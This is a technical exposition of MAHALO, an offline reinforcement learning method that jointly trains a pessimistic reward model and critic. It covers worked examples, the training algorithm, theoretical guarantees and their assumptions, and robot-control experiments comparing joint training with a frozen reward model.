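$$w + 2\beta(f-g) = 0, \qquad 2\alpha(g-r) - 2\beta(f-g) = 0.$$

The first equation gives $f = g - w/(2\beta)$. Substituting it into the second gives

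$$g = r - \frac{w}{2\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$ the results are:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward $r$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Excess use by the policy, $w$ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Fitted reward $g$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Critic $f$ | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Critic if the reward stays fixed at 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two actions are equally good, so the policy's true improvement over the data is zero. The critic's estimate is $0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.64$ for the policy and 0.70 for the data, a difference of −0.06. With the reward fixed at 0.7 and the same $\beta$, the difference would be only −0.02, so letting the reward vary makes the follower three times as pessimistic.

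Putting the best $g$ back into the objective shows why. The two penalties collapse into one,

$$\beta' (f - r)^2, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

so when every transition has a label, joint training amounts to ATAC with a smaller weight. Here $\beta'$ is 4/3 instead of 4. Li and colleagues also conclude that MAHALO behaves much like ATAC on fully labelled data, by bounding the critic's Bellman error under the true reward by twice the sum of the two errors.

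The smaller weight makes the policy more cautious. Suppose B's recorded reward is 0.5, so that A really is better. The optimal policy then takes A with probability $0.5 + 0.05\beta'$ when $\beta'$ is below 10, and always takes A otherwise. With $\beta = 4$, this probability is 70% if the reward is fixed and about 57% with joint training.

If one action has no labels, the objective for that action is $wf + \beta(f-g)^2$. When $w$ is positive, the minimum is at $f = g = 0$, the bottom of the allowed range. When $w$ is negative, $g$ goes to 1, the top. The range therefore limits how pessimistic the follower can be about an unlabelled action, so a developer has to set it carefully. The reward also jumps from one end of the range to the other when the policy's frequency of taking the action crosses the frequency in the data. This jump kept the policy at the half-and-half mix in the earlier two-action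 example, where B had no labels.

### From one step to many

In a longer task, $f$ includes later rewards, so lowering $f(s,a)$ might mean a worse reward now or a worse one later. It helps to ask what reward would make the critic exactly right. For any critic $f$, define

$$\hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',\pi)].$$

If the reward were $\hat r$, then $f$ would satisfy the Bellman equation for $\pi$ exactly. Zanette and colleagues use this idea to connect their critic's output to the policy update, and call the altered problem an induced MDP (Markov decision process, a task with states, actions and rewards). *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) defines the altered reward as the true reward plus the critic's Bellman error. Even ATAC's critic, which is trained on recorded rewards, is therefore equivalent to an exact evaluation of $\pi$ under a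 changed reward. MAHALO puts part of that change into a separate function, $g$.

The pessimistic term has a simple form in these terms. A lemma in Li and colleagues' proof says that the average of $f(s,\pi) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',\pi)]$ is the same over the states and actions that any policy visits. It always equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the critic's prediction at the start. Applying this to $\pi$ and to $\mu$ gives

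$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f) = \sum_{s,a} \big(d^\pi(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)\,\hat r(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on the pair. The follower is therefore lowering the implied reward where the policy goes more often than the data, and raising it where the policy goes less often. This is the one-step problem again, with $\hat r$ in place of $f$ and

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} - 1.$$

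The fraction is again the coverage ratio. If every recorded pair has its own label and its own entries in $f$ and $g$, and neither function reaches the edge of its range, the solution is $g = r - w/(2\alpha)$ and $\hat r = g - w/(2\beta)$.

So the reward can fall even where the policy acts exactly as the data do. For example, at a fork with two corridors, the data take each corridor half the time and the policy takes the right one 70% of the time. Inside the right corridor only one action is possible, so $f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)$ is zero and the first term of the objective puts no direct pressure on the critic there. But the policy is in that corridor 40% more often than the data, so $w$ is 0.4 and the corridor's reward falls. Training lowers this reward through the Bellman error. A lower value for turning right at the fork causes less Bellman error if the corridor's value is also lower, and the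 corridor's value can be lower if its reward is lower.

The learner never has to calculate $d^\pi$, which would require knowing which state-action pairs the policy visits. At pairs the policy reaches but the transition data lacks, $\mu(s,a)$ is zero, so neither penalty term constrains $\hat r$ directly, and only the limits of the function classes do. Adding reward labels would not help there, because the missing information is how the environment responds.

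The formula also shows that the two weights divide the pessimism between the reward's departure from its label, $g - r$, and the remaining Bellman error, $\hat r - g$, in the ratio $\beta$ to $\alpha$. Li and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 100,000 times $\beta$ for the D4RL locomotion tasks and at 100 times $\beta$ for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 100{,}000$ and $w = 0.4$, the fitted reward of a labelled transition would move by 0.000002, while the implied reward would move by 0.2. At such settings, $g$ is almost an ordinary fit wherever labels exist, and joint training changes it mainly where they are missing. The method therefore does little about wrong labels.

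*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) minimises the same three kinds of term over a critic and a reward model when the data record only a total reward for each trajectory, not a label for each transition. The label error compares that total with the sum of the fitted rewards along the trajectory, and a single weight multiplies both penalties. Trajectory totals leave the follower more freedom than transition labels do. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 fit a two-step trajectory with a total of 1 as well as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 do, and the data can distinguish them only if other trajectories share one of the steps.

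### The training algorithm

For neural networks, Li and colleagues modify ATAC's practical algorithm, which approximates the game with gradual updates. The policy, the reward model and each critic are networks with three hidden layers of 256 units.

Training begins with a warm start. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions, the critics learn the value of the behaviour policy, and the reward model learns to fit the labels. The main loop then runs for a million steps, each of which goes as follows:

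1. Draw a small batch from the reward dataset and another from the transition dataset.
2. For each of two critics, $f_1$ and $f_2$, compute the critic loss: $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_i)$ plus $\beta$ times its Bellman error under the current reward model.
3. Compute the reward loss: $\alpha$ times the error on the labels, plus $\beta$ times the sum of the two critics' Bellman errors.
4. Take a gradient step on both critics and on the reward model, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and scale back any network weights that have grown past a set limit.
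5. Take a gradient step on the policy to increase $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_1)$, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.
6. Move a delayed copy of each critic, called a target network, 0.5% of the way towards the current one.

The two losses couple the reward model and the critics. The reward loss leaves out $\mathcal L_\mu$, so the policy affects the reward model only through the critics' Bellman errors.

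The two critics and their delayed copies guard against overestimation, which can occur even when every reward is recorded. A critic learns from targets that include its own predictions at the next state, so one overestimate can lead to others. Using the lower of two delayed predictions makes this less likely. Cheng and colleagues found that this was not enough when the policy's actions differed greatly from the recorded ones, so ATAC averages two Bellman losses. MAHALO does the same, with $g(s,s')$ in place of the recorded reward in both.

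The policy trains on only the first critic's values. A common alternative is to use the lower of the two critics' values, but Cheng and colleagues report that this was unstable for small $\beta$, with the policy's loss swinging back and forth between the two critics. They also found the limit on the critics' weights essential for stable training across different values of $\beta$. The policy must also keep a minimum amount of randomness, which helps keep it from settling too early on a poor choice.

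MAHALO keeps ATAC's 1,000-fold ratio between the learning rates, but with this ratio the reward model, as well as the critic, must now keep up with the policy. An unlabelled reward may have to change across its full range when the policy starts to use an action more often than the data do. If the reward model lagged behind, the policy would temporarily train on a reward fitted against an earlier version of itself, and could gain from errors that the reward model had not yet corrected.

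The practical algorithm differs from the game in at least three ways. First, its policy step treats the critic as fixed, whereas a true leader would account for the critic's response. In the example where the reward is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, the leader's best choice was to take A about 57% of the time. Gradient steps against a single critic that keeps up with the policy would stop at about 63%, where the critic assigns both actions the same value.

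Using two critics also changes the balance between the terms, because the reward loss includes both critics' Bellman errors but includes the label error only once. In the one-step example this doubles the shift in the reward, giving $g = r - w/\alpha$, so action A's fitted reward would be 0.5 instead of 0.6. Doubling $\alpha$ would undo the change, so in practice tuning $\alpha$ can compensate for it.

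Randomness in the environment matters more. For finite data, Li and colleagues' theory subtracts from the Bellman error the part caused only by unpredictable next states, as Xie and colleagues did for known rewards. The practical loss omits this subtraction, so a reward model that takes the next state as input can reduce the loss by cancelling the randomness. Suppose an unlabelled action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a correct critic value of 4.5. The loss is zero if $g$ is 4.5 for the move to the worthless state and −4.5 for the move to the valuable one. Both rewards are badly wrong, although they average to the correct reward of 0. A limited range would keep $g$ from reaching these values, but the loss would still push it to give the worse outcome the higher reward. The problem does not arise when each action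 always leads to the same next state.

### The sense in which the reward is pessimistic

In MAHALO, the follower lowers the policy's advantage over the data. It can do this by raising the reward of actions the behaviour policy takes more often than the new policy, or by lowering the reward of actions the new policy takes more often. The pessimistic reward model therefore does not always predict rewards that are too low. In the one-step example, it predicts a reward of 0.8 for action B although every label is 0.7.

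When all the data is labelled, the average fitted reward equals the average label, because $g = r - w/(2\alpha)$ and the average of $w$ over the data is always zero. In the example, the fitted reward averages 0.70 over the data and 0.66 over the policy's own choices. A developer who checked only the average prediction on the training data would see no sign of pessimism.

Li and colleagues describe a version of MAHALO with absolute pessimism, which replaces $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)$ with $(1-\gamma)$ times the critic's prediction at the start. This removes the recorded behaviour from the comparison, so $w$ becomes $d^\pi/\mu$, which is never negative. With the same weights as before, the fitted reward is 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B. Both are below the label, and the reward is lower for the action that the policy takes more often. This version better matches the everyday meaning of a pessimistic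 reward, but it loses ATAC's protection against a badly chosen weight.

The distinction also qualifies Li and colleagues' claim that, when each state has its own entry in a table, MAHALO behaves similarly to UDS, a method that gives every unlabelled transition a reward of zero. They note that MAHALO, unlike UDS, still gives the correct reward to an unlabelled transition if the reward dataset contains the same move. The one-step formula suggests another difference, which is that MAHALO gives an unlabelled transition the lowest reward only if the policy visits it more often than it appears in the data, and otherwise gives it the highest.

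That high reward is a weaker incentive for the policy than it may seem, because the reward drops if the policy begins to visit the transition more often than it occurs in the data. This protection lasts only while the reward model continues to train against the policy.

### Reusing the learned reward

A reward model is often more useful than the policy trained on it, because developers can inspect it, use it to score other systems or train a new policy on it. Li and colleagues, however, call MAHALO's learned reward a by-product of the algorithm, and contrast their method with work that treats reward learning and policy learning as separate processes. Their experiments measure how well the policies perform and do not test the reward on its own.

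A good reason not to reuse $g$ as it stands is that a new policy can exploit it in the way joint training was meant to prevent. Take the case in which A's label is 0.5, B has no label and B's true reward is 0. Suppose training stops while the policy takes A 60% of the time and the data contain each action equally often. The policy takes B less often than it appears in the data, so $g$ gives B a reward of 1, which is the largest error the reward range allows. A new policy trained on the frozen $g$ would always take B and earn a true reward of 0, while the behaviour policy earns 0.25.

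The ordinary reward models that McKinney and colleagues froze failed in a similar way. With MAHALO, part of the risk comes from the design, since the follower has an incentive to assign high rewards where the first policy seldom goes. The absolute version lacks that incentive, but its reward is still not safe to reuse. If the first policy never takes B, then $w$ is zero for B, and neither the pessimistic term nor any label determines B's reward, so the network may output any value for it.

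With $\alpha$ as large as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the frozen reward stays close to the labels on labelled transitions, so a new policy that keeps to those transitions would receive roughly correct rewards. On other transitions, the reward depends as much on the first policy's behaviour as on the task. To train a second policy with the same protection, a developer would have to keep both datasets and let the reward model and critics adapt to the new policy.

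## The performance guarantee and its assumptions

As long as the reward model and critic keep adapting to the policy, MAHALO guarantees in theory that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy. Under stronger assumptions, it also guarantees that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Both guarantees concern the true reward, so they limit the harm from errors in the learned reward.

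### Why the policy does at least as well as the data

With unlimited data, the first guarantee has a short proof, which extends the one for ATAC. Write the follower's objective as

$$\Phi_\pi(f,g) = \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f,g) + \alpha\,\mathcal E_\nu(g).$$

If the labels are correct, the true value function $Q^\pi$ and the true reward $R$ incur no penalty, so $\Phi_\pi(Q^\pi,R)$ equals the policy's true improvement, $(1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\mu))$. The proof assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\pi$ and $\mathcal G$ contains $R$ (realizability), so the follower's minimum over $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ is at most this value.

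The rest is the same as for ATAC. The policy's score $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi)$ is at most the follower's minimum, and copying the behaviour policy scores zero. If the policy class $\Pi$ contains $\mu$ and the leader finds the best policy in $\Pi$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ therefore satisfies

$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal L_\mu(\hat\pi,f^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; \min_{f,g}\Phi_{\hat\pi}(f,g) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\big(J(\hat\pi)-J(\mu)\big).$$

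The proof doesn't require the data to cover any other policy, and it holds for all non-negative $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It uses realizability only for $\hat\pi$, but $\hat\pi$ isn't known in advance, so Li and colleagues assume realizability for every policy in $\Pi$.

The score is only a lower bound on the true improvement, so the true return can still fall during training if the policy switches from a good behaviour with a low worst case to a mediocre one with a higher worst case. However, the true return of an exact solution cannot be below $J(\mu)$.

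The behaviour policy satisfies this guarantee, so a method that only imitates the data does too. Like ATAC, MAHALO reduces to imitation when $\beta = 0$. In the earlier one-decision example, $\alpha = 0$ has the same effect, since the combined weight $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ is zero if either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero.

The behaviour policy may also be a low standard. If 90% of the recorded runs return 10 and 10% return 90, the average is 18, so the guaranteed return is 18 rather than 90.

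### The same guarantee with finite data

With finite data, the true functions may fit a little worse than some wrong ones. Let $N_T$ be the number of transitions and $N_R$ the number of reward labels. Let $k$ measure the combined size of the critic, reward and policy classes, and $k_R$ the size of the reward class alone. For finite classes, $k$ is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of combinations to the allowed probability of failure. With a thousand functions in each class and a 1% failure probability, $k \approx 25$.

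Li and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 states that, for any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with high probability,

$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi) \le \mathcal O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_T}} + \frac{\alpha R_{\max}^2 k_R}{N_R} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2 k}{N_T}\right]\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return, and $\mathcal O$ hides a constant factor. The square-root term comes from estimating $\mathcal L_\mu$ on a sample. The other two terms bound how much the true functions can lose by fitting the sample imperfectly. If the labels are exact, as Li and colleagues assume, the true reward fits every sample perfectly and the $\alpha$ term is unnecessary. With noisy labels, a flexible reward model can fit the noise and achieve a lower error than the true reward.

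All three terms vanish as the datasets grow, but a large $\beta$ needs a large dataset. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of ATAC on hopping robots, the learned policy failed to improve on the behaviour policy mainly at very large $\beta$, where the corresponding term dominates their bound.

### Competing with better policies

Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 compares $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ in the class. It has a statistical error for each dataset and two terms for behaviour outside the data:

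$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le \mathcal O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[V_{\max}\Big(\frac{C_T\,k}{N_T}\Big)^{1/3} + R_{\max}\Big(\frac{C_R\,k_R}{N_R}\Big)^{1/3}\right]\right) + \frac{\Delta_T+\Delta_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

$C_T$ and $C_R$ are error transfer coefficients. They measure how much larger an error can be on a distribution of interest, $\rho$, than on the data. Write $b_{f,g}(s,a)$ for the Bellman error of a critic and reward model under $\pi$. Then

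$$C_T \ge \max_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb E_\rho[b_{f,g}(s,a)^2]}{\mathbb E_\mu[b_{f,g}(s,a)^2]}, \qquad C_R \ge \max_{g}\frac{\mathbb E_\rho[(g(s,a)-R(s,a))^2]}{\mathbb E_\nu[(g(s,s')-R(s,s'))^2]}.$$

These coefficients can be finite even when the data never contain what the policy does. Suppose the true reward is proportional to a robot's speed and the reward model has the form $g = \theta \times \text{speed}$. All the labels are for speed 1, and the comparison policy runs at speed 2. An error in $\theta$ causes twice as much reward error at speed 2 as at speed 1, so the squared error is four times as large and $C_R = 4$. The coverage ratio from earlier would be infinite. But if the class of reward models also includes functions that curve away from a straight line above speed 1, $C_R$ is infinite too.

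The algorithm never uses $\rho$. It is a device of the proof, and one can choose it to make the bound as small as possible. Whatever behaviour $\rho$ leaves out goes into the other two terms:

$$\Delta_T = \sum_{s,a}\max\big(d^\pi-\rho,\,0\big)\,\big(-b_{f^\pi,g^\pi}\big), \qquad \Delta_R = \sum_{s,a}\max\big(|d^\pi-\mu|-\rho,\,0\big)\,\big|R-g^\pi\big|.$$

$\Delta_T$ measures how far the critic's values fall below what the fitted reward and next-state values imply, in places the comparison policy visits but $\rho$ does not cover. $\Delta_R$ measures reward errors wherever the comparison policy and the behaviour policy differ and $\rho$ does not cover the difference, including errors on actions that only the behaviour policy takes.

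Li and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that MAHALO can compete with any policy that both datasets support well. Because of the $\Delta_R$ term, MAHALO also needs evidence about how well the behaviour policy does if it is to beat that policy. In the earlier choice between A, with a labelled reward of 0.5, and B, with no labels, the behaviour policy takes each half the time. Both datasets cover the policy of always taking A well. If B's true reward is 0, always taking A earns 0.5, but MAHALO keeps the half-and-half mix and earns 0.25, however much data of this kind it gets. The bound allows for this gap because the follower can give B a reward of 1, which makes $\Delta_R = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

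The version with absolute pessimism doesn't need this evidence. Its bound includes reward errors only where the comparison policy goes more often than $\rho$, so the reward of B doesn't matter. Li and colleagues call this preferable in some sense, but that version isn't guaranteed to match the behaviour policy.

The extra condition matters for imitation, where Li and colleagues argue from Theorem 4.3 that a policy learned from expert demonstrations and other recordings stays within the expert's behaviour. Suppose A is the expert's action, with the maximum label of 1, and B is an unlabelled action from the other recordings. The follower can again give B a reward of 1, so switching from B to A gains nothing in the worst case. With finite weights, the follower can also give A a reward slightly below 1, and the best policy is still the half-and-half mix. The theorem alone doesn't rule out a high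 reward for B, though a reward model that generalises from the expert's transitions may. When the expert's actions are available, Li and colleagues suggest computing $\mathcal L_\mu$ on the expert's data only, which makes the expert the baseline.

### What a cube-root rate costs

Each statistical error shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the size of its dataset. Halving an error takes $2^3 = 8$ times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times. The two errors add, so collecting eight times as many transitions halves one of them but leaves the error from having too few labels unchanged.

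The cube root comes from using penalties instead of hard limits. $\mathcal L_\mu$ lies between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, so the follower can gain at most $2V_{\max}$ by accepting a misfit. Its mean squared Bellman error is therefore at most about $2V_{\max}/\beta$, and the typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt\beta$. Raising $\beta$ reduces this error but increases the error from sampling noise, which is proportional to $\beta/N_T$. Ignoring constants, the two errors are equal when $\beta = N_T^{2/3}$. A million transitions then give $\beta = 10{,}000$ and errors of 0.01 each, while eight million give $\beta = 40{,}000$ and errors of 0.005 each.

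Cheng and colleagues note that a version of ATAC with a hard limit on the Bellman error would have a square-root rate, so halving the error would take only four times the data. The comparison with the behaviour policy also has a square-root rate if $\beta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{N_T}$. In that comparison, the critic's Bellman errors cancel, so the critic's quality doesn't matter.

The theorem is more useful for showing how errors shrink than for estimating how large they are. Li and colleagues' simulated locomotion data had 3.4 million transitions, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the largest reward and the hidden constant are both 1, the transition error is about $66\,(C_T k)^{1/3}$. The expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 100, and the bound exceeds 100 once $C_T k$ reaches 4. For neural networks, $k$ is usually far larger. The proof in Li and colleagues' appendix also gives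 a larger label error than the theorem states. It has $V_{\max}^{1/3}R_{\max}^{2/3}$ in place of $R_{\max}$, which makes the error 4.6 times as large at this discount factor.

### Which assumptions each guarantee needs

| Assumption | No worse than the behaviour policy | Close to a well-covered policy |
|---|---|---|
| The classes contain the true reward and value functions | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes |
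| The policy class contains the behaviour policy | Yes | No, but it must contain the comparison policy |
| The data cover the comparison policy | No | Yes |
| Training solves the game | Yes | Yes |

**Realizability.** If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, every function that fits the data may overrate the same behaviour. Suppose the reward model can again output only $\theta$ times the speed. The robot walks at speed 1 in 90% of the data, with a label of 1, and runs at speed 2 in the other 10%, with no label. Running makes it fall, so its true reward is 0. When $\alpha$ is large, the walking labels force $\theta$ to be close to 1, so the reward model predicts a reward of about 2 for running. The policy learns always to run. Its predicted improvement over the average in the data is about $2 - 1.1 = 0.9$, while the true reward falls from 0.9 to 0. The follower can't prevent this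 reward exploitation because no reward function in its class penalizes falling.

A richer class would include a penalty for falling, but it would also increase the transfer coefficient, because the walking labels would no longer determine the reward for running. Small violations of realizability weaken the guarantee less. Cheng and colleagues' full analysis allows the best available critic some Bellman error and adds a corresponding term to the bound.

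Realizability for every policy is a strong requirement, but assuming only that the class contains $Q^*$, the value function of the best policy, is not enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves this even when completeness holds and the data cover the best policy. In the paper's example, the first action leads to one of two large groups of states with the same optimal value. The data contain the action that achieves this value in one group, the safe one, but not in the other. The learner has to work out which first action leads to the safe group, and the only direct clue is a difference $\Delta$ in average immediate reward. It can therefore know the optimal values almost exactly and still be unable to choose a safe policy. Reaching an expected loss of $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\min\{\sqrt{|\mathcal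 S|},\,1/\Delta^2\}$ samples, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This can be arbitrarily large, although the class has only four functions.

**Completeness** means that $\mathcal F$ contains, at least on the data, every function of the form $g(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',\pi)]$, where $f$ is a critic, $g$ a reward model and $\pi$ a policy. This expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The learner needs these functions to separate a critic's real Bellman error from the randomness of the next state.

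In the earlier example of an action that leads to a state worth 0 or 10, the targets are 0 and 9 and the best prediction is 4.5. A critic that outputs 3 has an average squared difference of 22.5. Subtracting the 20.25 caused by randomness leaves its true misfit, 2.25. If no function in $\mathcal F$ outputs a value closer to 4.5 than 3 is, the learner subtracts 22.5 instead, so the wrong critic appears to fit perfectly.

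The follower then has more wrong critics to choose from, and the policy becomes too cautious. The true value function still passes the test, so the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues list completeness among the assumptions of Proposition 4.4, but the proof doesn't need it, and Cheng and colleagues state the corresponding result for ATAC without it. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a similar limit for offline learning in general: with realizability alone and data from a single policy, the goal has to change from finding the best policy to matching the one that collected the data.

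Using a larger network may not help. Jiang and Xie point out that adding functions to a class can make completeness fail more badly, because the class must also contain the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each new function. Joint training makes the requirement stricter, since it must hold for every reward model in $\mathcal G$ and not just for the true reward. For known rewards, Jiang and Xie show that a constrained method needs completeness only for the comparison policy. For every other policy, realizability is enough to keep the lower bound valid.

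**A policy class that contains the behaviour policy.** If $\Pi$ leaves out $\mu$, the leader can't secure a score of zero. The proof then gives only

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi),$$

and the maximum may be negative. This can easily happen in practice. MAHALO's policy network draws actions from a single bell-shaped distribution, squashed to fit the allowed range. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single bell curve can't reproduce both. It can favour one side, or spread across the middle and sometimes hit the obstacle. The minimum randomness that the practical algorithm enforces also rules out an exact copy of a deterministic expert. A more flexible policy class would help with the drivers, but not with demonstrators who act on more than the recorded state, as may have happened in the human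 data on which ATAC failed.

**Solving the game.** Small optimisation errors have a limited effect on the comparison with the behaviour policy. Suppose the follower's objective ends up within $\delta$ of its minimum, and the policy's final score against that critic is at least $-\delta'$. The same proof then gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu) - \frac{\delta+\delta'}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both errors equal to 0.01, the loss is at most 2, while the largest possible return is 100. A developer can estimate the policy's score from data, but $\delta$ is unknown because nobody knows the true minimum. A reward model or critic that learns too slowly makes $\delta$ large.

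Li and colleagues' theory assumes an exact solution. Cheng and colleagues analyse a more realistic procedure for ATAC, which alternates between critic and policy as PSPI does. Their bounds add a term for the leader's optimisation error. With PSPI's exponential policy update, this term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The result applies to a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds, whereas the practical algorithm normally returns the last one. Cheng and colleagues know of an efficient version only for linear critics and policies built directly from them.

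A separate policy network creates a further difficulty, which Jiang and Xie describe as an open problem. The exponential update can improve the policy in each state independently, but a change to a network's parameters may improve the policy in one state and worsen it in another. Training balances these effects over the states in the data, but the comparison with a better policy depends on the states that policy would visit. A network can therefore do well on average over the data and badly in the states the better policy would visit. This difficulty doesn't arise in the comparison with the behaviour policy, because the relevant states are the ones in the data.

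## Experiments on robot control

The guarantees don't establish whether joint training does better in practice than fitting the reward model first and then freezing it. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. Joint training did much better when the only labels came from expert demonstrations marked with the maximum reward. When the labels were real rewards, it did better on one task, worse on two and about the same on the others.

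### Eight tasks and five kinds of data

Three of the tasks come from D4RL and reward a robot for moving forward. The robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and the halfcheetah, a two-dimensional runner. An episode ends early if the hopper or the walker leaves a healthy height range. The other five tasks come from Meta-World, where a robot arm has to reach a point, push an object, slide a plate, press a handle or press a button. The Meta-World score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal within 128 steps.

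In every scenario the learner has transitions of mixed quality, with actions. Each locomotion task has 3.4 million of them, from policies ranging from random to competent. Each arm task has 300 runs of a scripted controller with three levels of added noise. The scenarios differ in the expert data and the reward labels:

| Scenario | Expert data | Reward labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation from states | States | The maximum reward on every expert transition |
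| Imitation with actions | States and actions | The maximum reward on every expert transition |
| Expert rewards, no actions | States | True rewards on the expert transitions |
| Expert rewards and actions | States and actions | True rewards on the expert transitions |
| Sampled rewards | None | True rewards on a random part of the mixed data |

The expert data consist of about ten runs, or 10,000 transitions, for locomotion and 100 runs for the arm. In the last scenario, labels cover 1% of the locomotion data and half of the arm data.

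The reward prediction baseline is the direct test of joint training. It fits a reward network to the same labels, freezes the network and then runs ATAC on the predicted rewards. Its critic is as pessimistic as MAHALO's, but its reward model can't change in response to the policy. Li and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

### Joint training against a frozen reward

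These scores show the main pattern:

| Scenario | Task | Joint training | Frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from states | Halfcheetah | 61.2 | 36.0 |
| Imitation from states | Push | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| Expert rewards, no actions | Halfcheetah | 50.4 | 68.7 |
| Expert rewards, no actions | Push | 58.2 | 32.0 |
| Expert rewards and actions | Hopper | 87.7 | 105.6 |
| Expert rewards and actions | Halfcheetah | 48.4 | 64.4 |
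| Sampled rewards | Halfcheetah | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Sampled rewards | Push | 40.6 | 47.8 |

Across all eight tasks, the average scores compare as follows:

| Scenario | Joint training higher | Frozen reward higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from states | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitation with actions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert rewards, no actions | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert rewards and actions | 2 | 4 | 2 |
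| Sampled rewards | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Joint training wins 15 of the 16 imitation comparisons and ties the other. With real rewards, it wins 6, loses 12 and ties 6.

Many of these gaps are small. An average over ten runs varies by chance, and its standard error measures how much. If a gap counts as clear only when it is at least twice the standard error of the difference, joint training has 12 clear wins and no clear losses in imitation. With real rewards, it has two clear wins, both on push, and three clear losses.

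Two of those losses are on the halfcheetah, where the gaps are about 11 and 6 standard errors. The third, on the hopper, is less certain because the gap is only 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone could produce one or two gaps of that size in 40 comparisons. Joint training's scores on the hopper also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 7.3 against 0.3 for the frozen reward. The loss on push with sampled rewards is borderline, because evaluating 500 episodes per method gives the difference a standard error of about 3 points, before counting variation between training runs.

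Li and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic reward is critical for robust performance across tasks and scenarios. Their results support this for imitation but not for learning from real rewards. They acknowledge that in locomotion the frozen reward does well whenever the labels are real rewards. For the arm tasks, they write that it performs worse than MAHALO "in most cases", but MAHALO's average is higher in only 11 of the 25 comparisons, and nine of those are imitation. In the 15 arm comparisons with real rewards, MAHALO's average is higher in two, lower in seven and equal in six.

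The abstract also states that MAHALO consistently matches or outperforms specialised methods. This is broadly true for the hopper and the walker but has large exceptions on the arm. A baseline that predicts the missing actions and then runs ATAC on the labelled data beat MAHALO at pressing the handle in all five scenarios, for example by 96.6% to 75.4% in imitation from states.

On the reaching task, giving MAHALO the expert's actions surprisingly lowered its success rate from 65.0% to 24.6%, while ATAC trained on the expert's data alone reached 98.0%. The learned reward is probably not the cause, because an "oracle" version of ATAC that was given every reward showed a similar drop. It succeeded 88.8% of the time in the scenario without expert data, but only 51.6% of the time in the scenarios with it. Combining expert and noisy runs seems to have made the task harder for ATAC itself, and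 therefore for MAHALO, which builds on ATAC.

### Why the kind of label matters

Li and colleagues attribute the frozen model's poor imitation results to the constant reward it learns when every label is the maximum. On the halfcheetah, running and standing still then get the same reward, whereas joint training can lower the reward on the unlabelled transitions.

The frozen constant did surprisingly well on the hopper and the walker, scoring 97.5 and 77.2 in imitation from states, probably because their episodes end early when the robot falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward of 1, a robot that never falls earns 100, while one that falls after 50 steps earns about 40. So even a constant reward teaches the robot to stay upright. It doesn't help the halfcheetah in this way, because the halfcheetah's episodes don't end when it moves badly.

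Real rewards differ from one transition to the next, even in expert data, so a frozen model can learn what makes a transition better. It apparently learned enough on the halfcheetah, where with expert rewards it scored 68.7 without the expert's actions and 64.4 with them, compared with 63.6 for the oracle. Joint training scored about a quarter less than the frozen reward, probably because none of the mixed data had labels, so the follower could underrate good running that the frozen model had rated correctly.

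On push, reward models trained on expert labels generalized poorly to the rest of the data. Without the expert's actions, the frozen reward led to 32.0% success, compared with 91.8% for the oracle, and joint training recovered part of the difference. When the labels came from the mixed data, the frozen reward matched the oracle (47.8% against 46.0%), and joint training brought no further improvement.

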